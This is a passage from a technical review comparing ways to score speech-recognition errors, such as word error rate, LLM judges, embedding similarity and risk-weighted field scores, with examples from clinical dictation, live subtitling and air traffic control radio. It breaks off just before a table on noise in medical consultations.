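Ellis and colleagues then built a judge from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 218 of the utterances to improve its prompt with GEPA, a program in which a language model reviews the judge's mistakes and rewrites the prompt. The scoring penalized the judge most heavily for calling a significant error harmless. They used another 30 utterances to choose between prompts and held back 50 for the final test.

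| Compared with the agreed ratings | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 90% | 0.816 |
| Clinician A | 94% | 0.891 |
| Clinician B | 80% | 0.567 |

The judge matched the doctors' agreed ratings on 45 of the 50 pairs, which put its score between those of the two doctors. The doctors had an advantage because they had settled the agreed ratings in discussion with each other. Against the doctors' original ratings, the judge's kappa was 0.71 with clinician A and 0.50 with clinician B, while the doctors' kappa with each other was 0.51. The judge agreed with each doctor about as well as the doctors agreed with each other, or better, but its ratings were much closer to clinician A's.

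The test is too small to show that the judge rarely misses dangerous errors. The published F1 scores imply that only 11 to 13 of the 50 pairs had a significant impact, and that the judge identified 11 of them. Even if it missed none, its true miss rate could be as high as about one in five. The 95 percent confidence interval for its kappa runs from 0.65 to 0.93.

Several choices also limit how far the result extends. All the utterances contained errors, and their average WER was 51 percent, much higher than a recognizer would produce in good conditions. The same two eye specialists provided all the labels, although more than half of the utterances came from general practice. Ellis and colleagues suggest using more clinicians and more kinds of consultation.

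The result also depends on the model. Over five runs with the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average kappa of 0.79, the next best models about 0.64, and GPT-5 0.46. GEPA had tuned the prompt with Gemini, which probably explains part of the gap. A newer model may do better, but it would need its own test against clinicians, and its scores wouldn't be comparable with the old ones.

### Lost meaning and real consequences

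Not every change of meaning matters. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (November 2026), three linguists checked transcripts that CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper, made of conversation from 13 young British men, about five minutes each. They found 1,341 errors, affecting about 10 percent of the content. About 59 percent of the errors were substitutions, 37 percent deletions and 4 percent insertions.

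The linguists judged whether each substitution kept the original meaning, made sense in context and sounded like what the speaker said. They judged that 88.5 percent of substitutions lost the meaning. Ellis and colleagues' doctors, by contrast, rated about three in five faulty utterances as having no clinical impact. The two groups worked with different speech, and the linguists judged single substitutions while the doctors judged whole utterances, but they also answered different questions. In one of the linguists' examples, "I didn't know that" became "I don't know that", which changes the meaning but may not matter. A score that penalizes every change of meaning could therefore be nearly as indiscriminate as WER.

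Of the substitutions, 26.5 percent lost the meaning but made sense and sounded like the original, such as "I did look at that" transcribed as "I didn't look at that". People checking transcripts are likely to miss these. In a pilot study the linguists cite, fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns. The linguists' reference transcripts needed several rounds of review because early rounds missed errors. If a plausible error remains in the reference, every score based on that reference, including an LLM judge's, will count the error as correct.

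The linguists call their yes-or-no judgments relatively subjective. They also didn't rate deletions or insertions for meaning, although one deletion removed about 50 words.

### Wrong digits

For air traffic control, the main question is whether these scores change enough when a digit is wrong. No one seems to have published a test of embedding scores on radio transcripts with changed digits, but researchers have run such tests on other kinds of text.

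In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested BERTScore on financial sentences that differed only in their numbers. Sentences reporting revenue increases of 2 percent and 20 percent got a similarity of 0.97. "Revenue increased by 4%" was closer to the sentence with 40 percent (0.976) than to the one with 3.56 percent (0.964). One reason is that the model splits 3.56 into separate tokens, so it doesn't treat the number as a quantity.

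In their larger test, BERTScore gave the closest altered number a higher similarity than the farthest one in the same sentence in 92 percent of cases when the changes were random and 83 percent when they followed set rules, such as adding a zero. Across different sentences, it gave the pair with the smaller numerical change the higher similarity 67 percent of the time for random changes and 48 percent for rule-based ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. Using a model trained on financial text made almost no difference. BERTScore therefore responds to numbers within a sentence, but not on a consistent scale, so an average over a test set is a poor guide to how many numbers were wrong.

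Embeddings of whole sentences have a similar problem. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 13 embedding models could match a question, such as who owns over 15 percent of a company, to the correct one of two answers that differed only in the number. The models were right 54 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This test is harder than spotting a changed digit, because the model has to compare sizes.

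Deng and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to scoring a transcript. They put the numbers from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholder and compared the embeddings of neighbouring numbers. The similarities were close to 1 because the rest of the sentence dominated the embedding, and they were more spread out when the numbers stood alone. An air traffic instruction also surrounds its numbers with words that the recognizer usually gets right.

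Writing the numbers as words raised accuracy only slightly for most models. But Deng and colleagues used forms such as "twenty-four", while controllers usually read out single digits, as in "one two zero". Embeddings may handle single digits differently.

Older results from translation point the same way:

- In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised the BERTScore by 0.28 percent. The example came from a deliberate search for harmful changes that the score fails to penalize.
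- In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022), COMET, a trained translation score, reacted much less to wrong numbers and names than to wrong nouns. Two simpler scores that compare sequences of words or letters did the opposite.

An LLM judge doesn't have to rely on similarity, because its prompt can specify that every digit counts. But the prompt then determines how serious a wrong number is. The final prompt in Ellis and colleagues' study classes a dose of 10 mg becoming 100 mg as a significant error, but "once a day" becoming "twice a day" as a minor one, although that can double the amount of a drug the patient takes.

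The judge's task also matters. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rates AI-written controller replies from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including callsign, correctness and safety. It is given one correct reply as an example but accepts other wordings. This suits replies, which can be correct in many wordings, but a transcript of a flight level has only one correct value. The number errors planted in Chang and colleagues' pilot readbacks are closer to what a transcript judge would face, though they test how well language models check readbacks, not how well they score speech recognizers.

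Software can find a wrong digit without a language model, by normalizing the numbers and comparing them exactly. Huang and colleagues recommend combining embeddings with an explicit comparison of numbers. A language model is more useful for judging errors that exact comparison can't assess, such as "not so" for "not throat", or for deciding whether "hansa two one four" still identifies the aircraft. It can also estimate whether a wrong flight level is worse than a wrong taxiway, which exact comparison doesn't show, but the weights in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) come from licensed controllers.

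## The case for weighting errors by their consequences

A wrong callsign can send an instruction to the wrong aircraft, while a wrong name for the controller's station rarely does any harm. Some researchers therefore argue for giving each kind of error a weight based on the harm it could cause, and adding up the weights instead of counting the errors.

### Minor, standard and serious errors in live subtitles

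Broadcasters have graded errors in live subtitles for more than a decade. Many of these subtitles come from *respeaking*, in which a person repeats the programme to a speech recognizer, often in fewer words. WER counts every omitted word as an error, even if the shorter version means the same. Canada once required live captions to match the speech word for word with 95 percent accuracy. *Fit for What Purpose?* (Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen, 2025) reports that only 19 percent of 265 programmes met that standard.

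The *NER model*, developed by the subtitling researcher Pablo Romero-Fresco, allows for such editing:

Accuracy = (N − E − R) / N × 100

N is the number of words in the subtitles. E is the total penalty for edition errors, which come from the captioner's changes, and R is the total penalty for recognition errors. A human evaluator grades each error:

| Grade | Penalty | Effect on the viewer |
|---|---|---|
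| Minor | 0.25 | Notices the error but can still follow the text |
| Standard | 0.5 | Loses information or can't make sense of the text |
| Serious | 1 | Reads something false that looks correct |

Editing that keeps the meaning loses no points, and subtitles need a score of at least 98 to pass. GALMA's *Respeaking*, a guide from Romero-Fresco's research group, notes that viewers don't recognize serious errors as errors.

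The NER model ranks the two faulty transcripts of the Lufthansa instruction correctly. The one with flight level 110 instead of 120 has ten words and one serious error, so it scores 90. In "hansa two one four descending level one two zero", an evaluator would probably mark "hansa" and "descending" as minor errors and accept "level" for "flight level". That transcript would then score 94.4, although its WER is three times as high.

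Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC (2019), replaced the word-for-word test with the NER model and required a score of 98 from March 2020. Evaluators compare ten minutes of captions with a full transcript. They first check whether a caption keeps the full meaning. If it doesn't, they check whether it is understandable but false, and deduct a full point if so. In a trial, evaluators with only three hours' training scored inconsistently, so the CRTC requires certified evaluators.

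The CRTC's guidelines also forbid evaluators to consider how important the topic is, because they can't know the viewer's priorities. Evaluators deduct the same one point for a wrong football score as for a wrong evacuation address. The NER model therefore measures how badly an error misleads the viewer, but not what could happen as a result.

Adding up penalties can also let many small errors outweigh a few grave ones. *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* (Romero-Fresco and Fresno, 2023) compared automatic captions by Microsoft and Google for 58 minutes of British television in 2018. Google's software made about 28 errors a minute and Microsoft's about 21, but 35 percent of Microsoft's errors were standard or serious, compared with 20 percent of Google's. That is about 7 such errors a minute for Microsoft and 6 for Google. Microsoft still scored higher, 96 percent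 to 95.5, because Google's many minor errors, often in punctuation, gave it a larger total penalty. A sample of 1,500 words could also contain 30 serious errors and still reach the pass mark of 98.

Grading by hand is also slow. Romero-Fresco, Alonso Amigo and Alonso Bacigalupe (2024) describe the NER model as complex and time-consuming. In conference slides, Romero-Fresco and Fresno (2023) reported a 40 percent success rate for automated grading. The software handled minor errors well but sometimes confused standard errors with serious ones. The equivalent mistake on the radio would be to confuse a missing flight level with a wrong one.

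Newer language models may grade errors better. In *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, Nguyen and Zang (2026) had one rate every wrong character in text read from images, from 0 for a cosmetic change to 1 for a false reading that looks right. The tenth of errors it rated worst contained 81 to 92 percent as much damage as the tenth that readers rated worst, compared with 29 to 55 percent for the top tenth of a list sorted by ordinary character error rate. For scoring whole transcriptions, however, normalized character error rate matched readers' ratings as well as the model's weights did, or better.

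### Three scores for ground control at Changi

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, published in May 2026 by a group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, weights information by its importance. The researchers took about 1,000 utterances (1.2 hours of speech) from the ground control frequencies at Changi Airport in March 2025. They left out utterances without an identifiable callsign, and a licensed controller and a commercial pilot reviewed the rest.

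Five licensed controllers from the tower at Beijing Capital Airport rated how much missing or misunderstanding each kind of field would affect safety. The researchers averaged the ratings and scaled them from 0 to 1. Callsigns got 1.00. Runways got 0.95, as did conditions, which are restrictions on an instruction, such as a point the aircraft must not pass. Taxiways got 0.90, vehicles 0.65, frequencies 0.30, the controller's station 0.25 and greetings 0.05.

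The simplest score is *risk-weighted recall*:

Risk-weighted recall = total weight of the fields recovered / total weight of the fields in the reference

A field counts as recovered only if the system labels it correctly and its words overlap with the reference by more than 90 percent. One wrong word is enough to make a short field, such as a callsign, fail this test.

The *action score* also considers the type of instruction. The framework has nine types, each with a list of critical fields. For one utterance,

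Action score = r × Σ(w × m) / Σw

The sums run over the critical fields for that type. Each field has a weight w, and m is 1 if the system got the field right and 0 if it didn't. If the system identified the type correctly, r is 1. Otherwise r is 0 for high-risk types such as HOLD and TAXI, 0.4 for medium-risk types such as CONTACT, and 0.8 for low-risk types such as GREET. Mistaking a hold instruction for something else therefore scores zero, even if every field is right. The *risk score* is the average over all utterances, and despite its name, higher is better.

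The *strict score* is the share of utterances in which the type and every critical field are right.

### A wrong frequency and a wrong callsign

A CONTACT instruction tells a pilot to call another controller on a new frequency. Its critical fields are the callsign, the frequency and the controller's station, which have weights of 1.00, 0.30 and 0.25, for a total of 1.55. Suppose the controller says "singapore two one four contact ground one two four decimal three". The table shows what happens if the recognizer gets one word wrong and the system identifies everything else correctly.

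| Error | WER | Fields correct | Action score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station: "tower" for "ground" | 9.1% | 2 of 3 | 1.30 / 1.55 = 0.84 | 0 |
| Frequency: 124.5 for 124.3 | 9.1% | 2 of 3 | 1.25 / 1.55 = 0.81 | 0 |
| Callsign: 215 for 214 | 9.1% | 2 of 3 | 0.55 / 1.55 = 0.35 | 0 |

Only the action score distinguishes the wrong callsign from the other two errors. If the system gets all three fields right but mistakes the instruction for another type, the action score is 0.40.

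### Results on transcripts and on speech

The researchers first gave 11 large language models human transcripts of the utterances, without examples or extra training. The table shows four of the models and, for comparison, their F1 for fields with every field weighted equally.

| Model | F1 for fields | Risk score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
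| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.16 |

The best risk score was 0.69. GPT-5.1 had the best strict score, but even with clean text it got the type or a critical field wrong in more than half of the utterances. Runways were a particular weak point, and several models got less than about a fifth of them right. Those figures rest on few cases, because runways made up only 1.4 percent of the labelled fields.

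Weighting the fields made little difference by itself. For all 11 models, the weighted field score was within 0.03 of the unweighted one, and both scores ranked the models in the same order. Requiring a complete instruction changed the results much more, including which model came first.

In a second test, four versions of Whisper and another recognizer, wav2vec2, transcribed the recordings, and GPT-4o-mini extracted the instructions from their output. The risk score fell from 0.45 to at most 0.07, and the strict score was 0.00 for all five recognizers. With Whisper Large, the F1 for instruction types fell only from 0.42 to 0.38, but the F1 for fields fell from 0.62 to 0.21. The system often still identified the type of instruction but lost the callsign or the taxiway.

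These results don't show how well a good system would do. The test used only one language model, which was small and already old, and its strict score was 0.16 even on perfect transcripts. The study doesn't mention adapting the recognizers to radio speech, which greatly lowers Whisper's WER. It also reports no WER and doesn't explain how it handled numbers in the recognizers' output. If the scoring program compared "214" with "two one four" as text, some callsigns counted as missing may have been recognized correctly.

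### Whose weights?

Five people from one control tower are a small basis for a set of weights. The May framework also covers only traffic on the ground, so it has no weights for flight levels or headings and can't score the Lufthansa instruction. Chang and colleagues, from the same group, addressed both problems in an August 2026 follow-up. They surveyed 40 controllers, 30 in China and five each in Singapore and India, and tested language models on 500 transcripts of American and European radio speech.

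| Field | May weight (5 controllers) | August weight (40 controllers) |
|---|---|---|
| Callsign | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altitude or flight level | none | 1.00 |
| Runway | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Taxiway | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Heading | none | 0.80 |
| Condition | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Frequency | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Controller's station | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Most of the weights are similar, but the weight for conditions fell by almost half, perhaps partly because the label covers different things. On the ground, a condition often limits where an aircraft may go, while in the August data the label also covers warnings such as "caution the wake turbulence".

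The ratings also depend on how the question is asked. When the 40 controllers rated kinds of information from 0 to 10, they put callsigns (8.78) above headings (7.15), but when they rated specific recognition errors, they put a wrong heading (8.20) above a wrong callsign (7.20).

The exact weights made little difference when Chang and colleagues compared eight models. Giving every field the same weight changed no model's score by more than about 0.02 and left the models in the same order. Weights do help with judging single outputs. Controllers rated 200 outputs for how well they preserved the meaning of the instruction, and these ratings correlated more strongly with a risk-weighted F1 (0.53) than with ordinary F1 (0.44).

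Fixed weights also don't account for the situation. Hearing flight level 240 as 250 gets the same penalty as hearing it as 340, whether or not another aircraft is at the misheard level. Chang and colleagues say that their weights express relative importance, not the probability of an accident, so they can't replace safety requirements from a hazard analysis.

A language model could judge each error in context, but it may underestimate the danger. Chang and colleagues asked models to rate the risk in their 1,000 pilot readbacks. GPT-4o-mini, without examples, rated 46 percent of them too low. Small models trained on the task chose the right level for 91 to 94 percent. This mainly shows that they learned the scheme, because each kind of planted error had a fixed risk level.

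### Invented and missing values

Like field accuracy, risk-weighted recall misses invented values because it counts only fields in the reference. Suppose the recognizer transcribes the CONTACT instruction correctly but turns static at the end into "runway two zero". Risk-weighted recall and the action score are both still 1, and the instruction passes the strict test, because a runway isn't a critical field of a CONTACT instruction. The weighted field score is labeled an F1 in the May study's results table, which would penalize invented values, but the published formula is a recall.

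A weighted version of slot error rate would penalize invented fields, because it divides the total weight of all wrong, missing and invented fields by the total weight in the reference. The invented runway would then add 0.95 / 1.55, or 61 percentage points, to the error rate. Chang and colleagues' August framework includes a weighted F1 that penalizes invented fields, but their main score does not penalize them.

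WER itself can also be weighted. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted WER for farmers' spoken questions. It gives more weight to errors in words such as those for crops and chemicals. One common error turned the Hindi word for medicine or pesticide into the word for a claim. In an earlier comparison of Hindi recognizers, the weights changed the ranking, unlike in the Changi results. The system with the best WER came fifth on the weighted rate.

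The action score also penalizes a missing value as much as a wrong one, although a controller is more likely to notice a missing value. The NER model deducts half as much for lost information as for false information. Under that rule, a CONTACT instruction without its frequency would score 0.90, and one with a wrong frequency would still score 0.81.

### Averages that hide a grave error

A weighted average can hide a single dangerous error. In the May framework, the other fields in an instruction dilute the penalty for a wrong callsign. A taxi instruction scored on its callsign, taxiway and runway gets 1.85 / 2.85, or 0.65, when only the callsign is wrong. The same error in a CONTACT instruction gives 0.35, although the framework classes taxi instructions as higher risk. The overall risk score counts every utterance equally, so a perfectly transcribed greeting can offset a failed hold instruction.

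Chang and colleagues' answer is a geometric average. For one instruction,

Score = exp(Σ w × ln(ε + m) / Σw)

where ε is 0.00001, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If the missed fields make up a share q of the total weight, the score is about ε to the power q, so even one important miss brings it close to zero. In one of their examples, "flight level 240" becomes "flight level 250". The ordinary weighted average is 0.68 and the geometric score is 0.02. With the May weights, the CONTACT instruction would get 0.11 for the wrong frequency and 0.0006 for the wrong callsign.

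The geometric score correlated at 0.68 with the controllers' ratings, compared with 0.59 for the ordinary weighted average of the same fields. In a separate test, controllers chose the safer of two outputs. The geometric score matched their choices 76 percent of the time, against 64 percent for the ordinary average and 41 percent for F1. The pairs in that test favoured the new scores over F1, because in every pair the output with the higher F1 had lost a critical field.

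The choice of ε also matters more than Chang and colleagues suggest. They report that their scores did not change when they varied it over four orders of magnitude, but by their formula, increasing ε to 0.001 would raise the score for the wrong frequency from 0.11 to 0.26.

Strict scoring needs no such constant, and correct fields cannot make up for a wrong one. But it gives zero for a wrong station name as well as a wrong callsign, so it loses the distinction the weights were meant to make. Both the strict and geometric scores are also averaged over the whole test set, so one wrong callsign in 1,000 instructions lowers the result by at most 0.001. A separate count of instructions with an error in a high-weight field, such as a callsign or flight level, would show that error.

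## Does a lower word error rate bring fewer dangerous errors?

The case for using WER first assumes that the recognizer with the lower WER usually also gets fewer callsigns, levels and headings wrong.

A lower WER guarantees fewer errors in critical fields only if the new recognizer makes fewer errors in total than the old one made in those fields. Suppose the old recognizer makes 100 word errors on a test, 60 of them in critical fields. If the new one makes fewer than 60 errors in total, it must also make fewer in critical fields. If it makes 85, it may have corrected 15 greetings and still make 60 critical errors, or it may have corrected 30 greetings and got 15 more digits wrong, which raises the critical errors to 75.

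### Travel requests

*Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy* (Wang, Acero and Chelba, 2003) describes an early experiment in which software understood spoken requests for flight information better despite a worse WER. For each request, the software had to identify the task, such as listing flights, and fill in slots, such as the departure city.

Wang and colleagues ran the same recognizer with two language models. The ordinary one estimated each word from the two words before it. The task-based one described each request as a task with slots and used ready-made grammars for items such as dates and city names. The same understanding software processed both sets of transcripts. The test used 469 requests, first with a commercial recognizer and then with one adapted to this kind of speech.

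| Recognizer and language model | WER | Wrong task | Slot errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, ordinary | 8.2% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| Commercial, task-based | 12.0% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| Adapted, ordinary | 6.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Adapted, task-based | 7.6% | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| Human transcript | – | 2.3% | 5.1% |

The task-based model made its extra errors mostly in words that didn't matter. In a request for a flight from Memphis to Tacoma, it wrote "the flights" for "that flies", which is two word errors, but it got both cities right. The ordinary model turned "Alaska airlines" into "last the airlines" and lost the airline slot. The task-based model could also add false information, as when it changed "New York City area" to "New York City Arizona" and the software took Arizona as a slot.

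With the adapted recognizer, the advantage in slot errors shrank to 0.2 points, and Wang and colleagues suggest that slot errors follow WER more closely when WER is low. The design also favoured the task-based model, because the understanding software used the same model. A wrong task made every slot in the request count as wrong, so some of the reduction in slot errors came from identifying more tasks correctly. The result shows that changing what a recognizer expects to hear can raise WER and still improve understanding, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

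The evidence for WER was stronger in other travel systems. Sanders and Le (2004), in *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator*, analysed more than 1,700 phone calls to eight trip-planning systems. Callers completed fewer trips as WER rose, and the relationship was roughly linear even at high WER. But most calls with a WER of up to 50 percent still succeeded, and some systems with only moderately good recognition did well. WER also had a weaker effect in 2001 than in 2000, which Sanders and Le attribute to better ways of completing the task despite recognition errors. A caller who hears the wrong city can correct it, so the number of completed trips is a poor measure of errors that nobody notices.

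### Prague and Vienna

Helmke and colleagues compared WER with command recognition on operational air traffic speech, using 6,094 commands from 12 controllers at Prague and 4,417 from 41 controllers at Vienna. For each airport, the same software extracted commands from a human transcript and from the output of three versions of a recognizer. The weakest version was trained on a single speaker. Another was trained on many speakers, and the third had the same training as that one but also received a list of the callsigns under the controller's responsibility.

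| Transcript | WER | All commands | Callsigns | DESCEND | DIRECT_TO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prague, human | 0% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Prague, many speakers | 2.3% | 96.5% | 98.7% | 98.3% | 95.1% |
| Prague, many speakers and callsign list | 2.8% | 96.6% | 98.2% | 99.0% | 87.8% |
| Prague, one speaker | 13.5% | 76.8% | 88.5% | 76.1% | 77.3% |
| Vienna, human | 0% | 94.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 91.0% |
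| Vienna, many speakers | 5.1% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 95.9% | 86.6% |
| Vienna, many speakers and callsign list | 6.7% | 88.6% | 91.6% | 95.4% | 82.2% |
| Vienna, one speaker | 9.5% | 82.7% | 87.8% | 86.5% | 77.3% |

At both airports, the weakest recognizer has the highest WER. At Vienna, all three recognizers rank in the same order by WER as in every other column. The four sets of pilot recordings from London also rank in the same order by WER and by commands recognized.

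At Prague, the two better recognizers had similar WERs and overall command recognition rates. The version with the callsign list had a WER half a point higher, but its command recognition rate was 0.1 points higher, a difference of about six commands. It was worse at recognizing DIRECT_TO commands, which send an aircraft straight to a named point. The share recognized fell from 95.1 to 87.8 percent, or from about 18 failures to 45 out of 370, too large a change to put down to chance. Recognition of DESCEND commands improved from 98.3 to 99.0 percent, or from about 16 failures to 9 out of 925, which could easily be chance. Helmke and colleagues don't explain the fall in DIRECT_TO, and neither WER nor the overall command rate would have shown it.

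Errors in altitude can also grow much faster than WER. At Vienna, WER was 6.7 percent for the version with the callsign list and 9.5 percent for the one trained on a single speaker, an increase of less than half. The failure rate on DESCEND commands nearly tripled, from 4.6 to 13.5 percent.

Comparing WER between airports is less reliable. The one-speaker version had a WER four percentage points lower at Vienna than at Prague, but it recognized slightly fewer callsigns at Vienna, 87.8 percent against 88.5.

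### Why so many commands survive

The Prague commands averaged seven words. If word errors were independent and every word had to be right, a WER of 2.8 percent would leave about 82 percent of commands intact, but the software recovered 96.6 percent. At a WER of 13.5 percent, the same calculation gives 36 percent, but the software recovered 76.8 percent.

Several things explain the gap:

- The software doesn't need every word. It looks for complete commands first and then for incomplete ones that lack the usual keywords, so "descend two one zero" can still give a descent to 210.
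- WER counts errors in greetings and other words that belong to no scored command.
- Errors cluster, so the same number of wrong words damages fewer commands.
- The software always knows which aircraft are in the air, even when the recognizer doesn't, and can match a damaged callsign to one of them.

Command recognition can tolerate only so many word errors. At Prague, it fell by 2.0 points over the first 2.3 points of WER. Between a WER of 2.8 and 13.5 percent, it fell by about 1.9 points for each further point. The same reduction in WER can therefore improve command recognition twice as much for a poor recognizer as for a good one. The improvement also depends on the software that reads the transcript.

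### Frankfurt and the simulators

In 2022, Kleinert, Shetty and colleagues tested a recognizer in a simulator of Frankfurt airport with 14 apron controllers, who direct aircraft where they park and taxi (*Apron Controller Support by Integration of Automatic Speech Recognition*). The recognizer's WER was 3.1 percent, and the system recognized 97.4 percent of callsigns and 91.8 percent of commands. The Prague system had almost the same WER, 2.8 percent, but recognized 96.6 percent of commands, so the Frankfurt system failed on more than twice the share of commands.

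Recognition rates varied widely by type of command. The system recognized 98.4 percent of CONTACT commands but only 69.6 percent of GIVE_WAY commands, which tell one aircraft to let another pass. The GIVE_WAY rate was low because controllers phrase these commands in many ways that the extraction software doesn't cover. For HOLD_SHORT, which tells a pilot to stop before a runway or taxiway, the system missed 9.9 percent of commands but got only 0.8 percent wrong.

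The Frankfurt figures above come from recordings that people had correctly split into transmissions. During the live trial, the system had to detect the start and end of each transmission from the sound. WER rose from 3.1 to 5.0 percent, command recognition fell to 88.7 percent, and the share of callsigns wrong or missed rose from 2.6 to 4.7 percent. Every measure worsened along with WER, with the same speakers and the same extraction software.

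A recognizer can have a lower WER for one group of speakers than for another and still get a larger share of their callsigns and commands wrong. Kleinert, Venkatarathinam and colleagues, in *Easy Adaptation of Speech Recognition to Different Air Traffic Control Environments*, adapted Mozilla's open recognizer DeepSpeech to recordings from Prague and Vienna. In simulated sessions, its WER was 1.1 percent for Prague and 2.6 percent for Vienna. But the rate of wrong or invented callsigns was 3.9 percent for Prague and 3.0 percent for Vienna, and the rate of wrong or invented commands was 2.9 percent for Prague and 1.4 percent for Vienna.

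Based on the average utterance length, the Prague test had only about 50 word errors, but the software got about 13 callsigns wrong or invented them. It made no such errors on the human transcripts. The Vienna test had about 130 word errors, which added only about five wrong or invented callsigns to those the software already produced from human transcripts. These counts are too small to show that Prague callsigns are harder in general, but they show that a WER of about 1 percent can leave one callsign in 25 wrong.

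### Daytona Beach

Park and Yang kept the recordings fixed and changed only the training. Four of their nine fields describe the kind of message or name a facility: intent type, instruction family, clearance type, and the facility or controller named in a handoff. Adding synthetic speech to the training data lowered WER from 26.09 to 21.88 percent, and the fields changed as follows.

| Field | Number in the references | Intact, real recordings only | Intact, with synthetic speech |
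|---|---|---|---|
| Full callsign | 133 | 79 | 76 |
| Intent type | 127 | 81 | 85 |
| Instruction family | 96 | 59 | 66 |
| Runway | 74 | 61 | 66 |
| Taxiway | 50 | 40 | 42 |
| Clearance type | 49 | 30 | 30 |
| Handoff or facility | 26 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading | 23 | 17 | 16 |
| Frequency | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| All fields | 586 | 386 | 402 |

The model made 77 fewer word errors but preserved only 16 more fields, and 12 of those 16 were in the four field types that describe the kind of message or name a facility. It did slightly worse on callsigns and headings. Park and Yang suggest that it did better on runways because the airport has few of them and the synthetic speech repeated them often, whereas callsigns combine names, letters and digits in many ways.

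The number of intact fields rose in 25 transmissions, fell in 17 and stayed the same in 103, so chance could explain the overall change. Callsign recognition did not visibly improve, even though WER fell by four points.

Larger reductions in WER did come with more intact fields. Training on local recordings cut WER from 66.84 to 26.09 percent and raised the number of intact fields from 288 to 386, far more than chance would produce. Two more models, trained on data that was 50 and 70 percent synthetic speech, each had a WER of 24.23 percent and 393 intact fields. All five models therefore rank in the same order by WER and by total intact fields, though not by intact callsigns alone.

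The WER gain may also be smaller than it looked. Training starts from random choices, set by a number called a *seed*, so the same recipe gives a somewhat different model with each seed. Park and Yang trained both versions again with five seeds each. The mean WER was 24.44 percent with real recordings only and 23.57 percent with synthetic speech added, a gain of 0.875 points instead of 4.21. Adding synthetic speech lowered WER with three seeds and raised it with two. The five differences have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so chance could explain the average gain. The new runs also followed a revised procedure, which may have contributed to the smaller gain.

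The earlier paired test on the 145 transmissions gave strong evidence that two particular trained models differ, but not that adding synthetic speech would help again. Among the five models trained only on real recordings, WER ranged from 23.36 to 25.27 percent, so the seed alone can change WER by nearly two points. Park and Yang didn't rescore the fields for the new models, so it is unknown whether callsign accuracy varies with WER from seed to seed.

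### Many recognizers on the same speech

Air traffic studies usually compare only a few recognizers. Two 2026 benchmarks outside aviation compare more recognizers on names and values that a transcript must get exactly right.

*KeyASRBench* (Wei and Zhao, 2026) tested seven recognizers on 10 hours of Chinese and English speech, mostly podcasts and discussions, with 4,723 key phrases marked, such as product names and technical terms. Its *keyword error rate* is the number of missing and extra key phrases divided by the number in the reference. On Chinese, StepAudio and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had nearly equal ordinary error rates, 5.31 and 5.35 percent, but keyword error rates of 18.87 and 33.49 percent. On English, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a lower WER than StepAudio, 5.95 percent against 6.27, but about twice the keyword error rate, 14.87 percent against 7.51.

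Wei and Zhao may have widened this gap by deliberately favouring clips on which three systems had made errors, because Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was one of the three and StepAudio wasn't. But four other systems also had similar English WERs, from 8.52 to 8.74 percent, while their keyword error rates ranged from 15.8 to 22.2 percent.

Larger differences in WER were more informative. Wei and Zhao sorted each system's clips into five bands by WER, from under 2 percent to 20 percent or more. For all seven systems, the keyword error rate rose from each band to the next. Part of this rise is automatic, since a wrong key phrase also adds word errors to its clip.

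Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceCodeBench*, tested 19 recognizers on 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 values such as phone numbers, dates, web addresses and file paths. The Spearman rank correlation between WER and the share of values recovered was −0.28, where −1 would mean that systems with a lower WER always recovered more values and 0 would mean no relation. The system with the lowest WER, 4.3 percent, came twelfth in values recovered, at 84.5 percent, while another with a WER of 9.3 percent recovered 90.1 percent. The only system with a very high WER, 57.3 percent, also recovered by far the fewest values, 33.9 percent.

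The correlation depends partly on how the researchers computed WER. It was −0.73 in the first version of the benchmark, which had 12 systems. For the second version, Baumgartner and colleagues added seven systems and stopped counting differences in format, such as "212" for "two one two", as errors. Either step could have changed the result. Many of the values are also unlike radio speech. Many of the failures were in web addresses and file paths, which depend on dots and slashes that this WER leaves out. Systems recovered 93.7 percent of numbers and measurements but only 65.9 percent of web and network addresses. WER does count every digit of a callsign, so it probably predicts errors in callsigns better than errors in file paths.

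### Noise in a consulting room

The consequences of errors can also change a lot while WER barely changes. Jiang, Guo and colleagues showed this for medicine in *Beyond WER*, a June 2026 paper that shares its short title with the one on LLM judges. They added background noise to recordings of 272 consultations, about 52 hours in all, in which actors played the patients. Whisper Large-v3 transcribed the recordings, and a language model, Qwen3, turned each transcript into a structured medical note. Another model, GPT-5.2, compared each note with facts that physicians had checked and scored it from 1 to 5. The researchers called a note unsafe if it scored 1 or 2, which meant it had at least one error that could plausibly put the patient at risk.

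The table shows the results for steady noise, such as traffic or office hum. The noise level is given as the ratio of speech to noise in decibels, so a lower figure means more noise.

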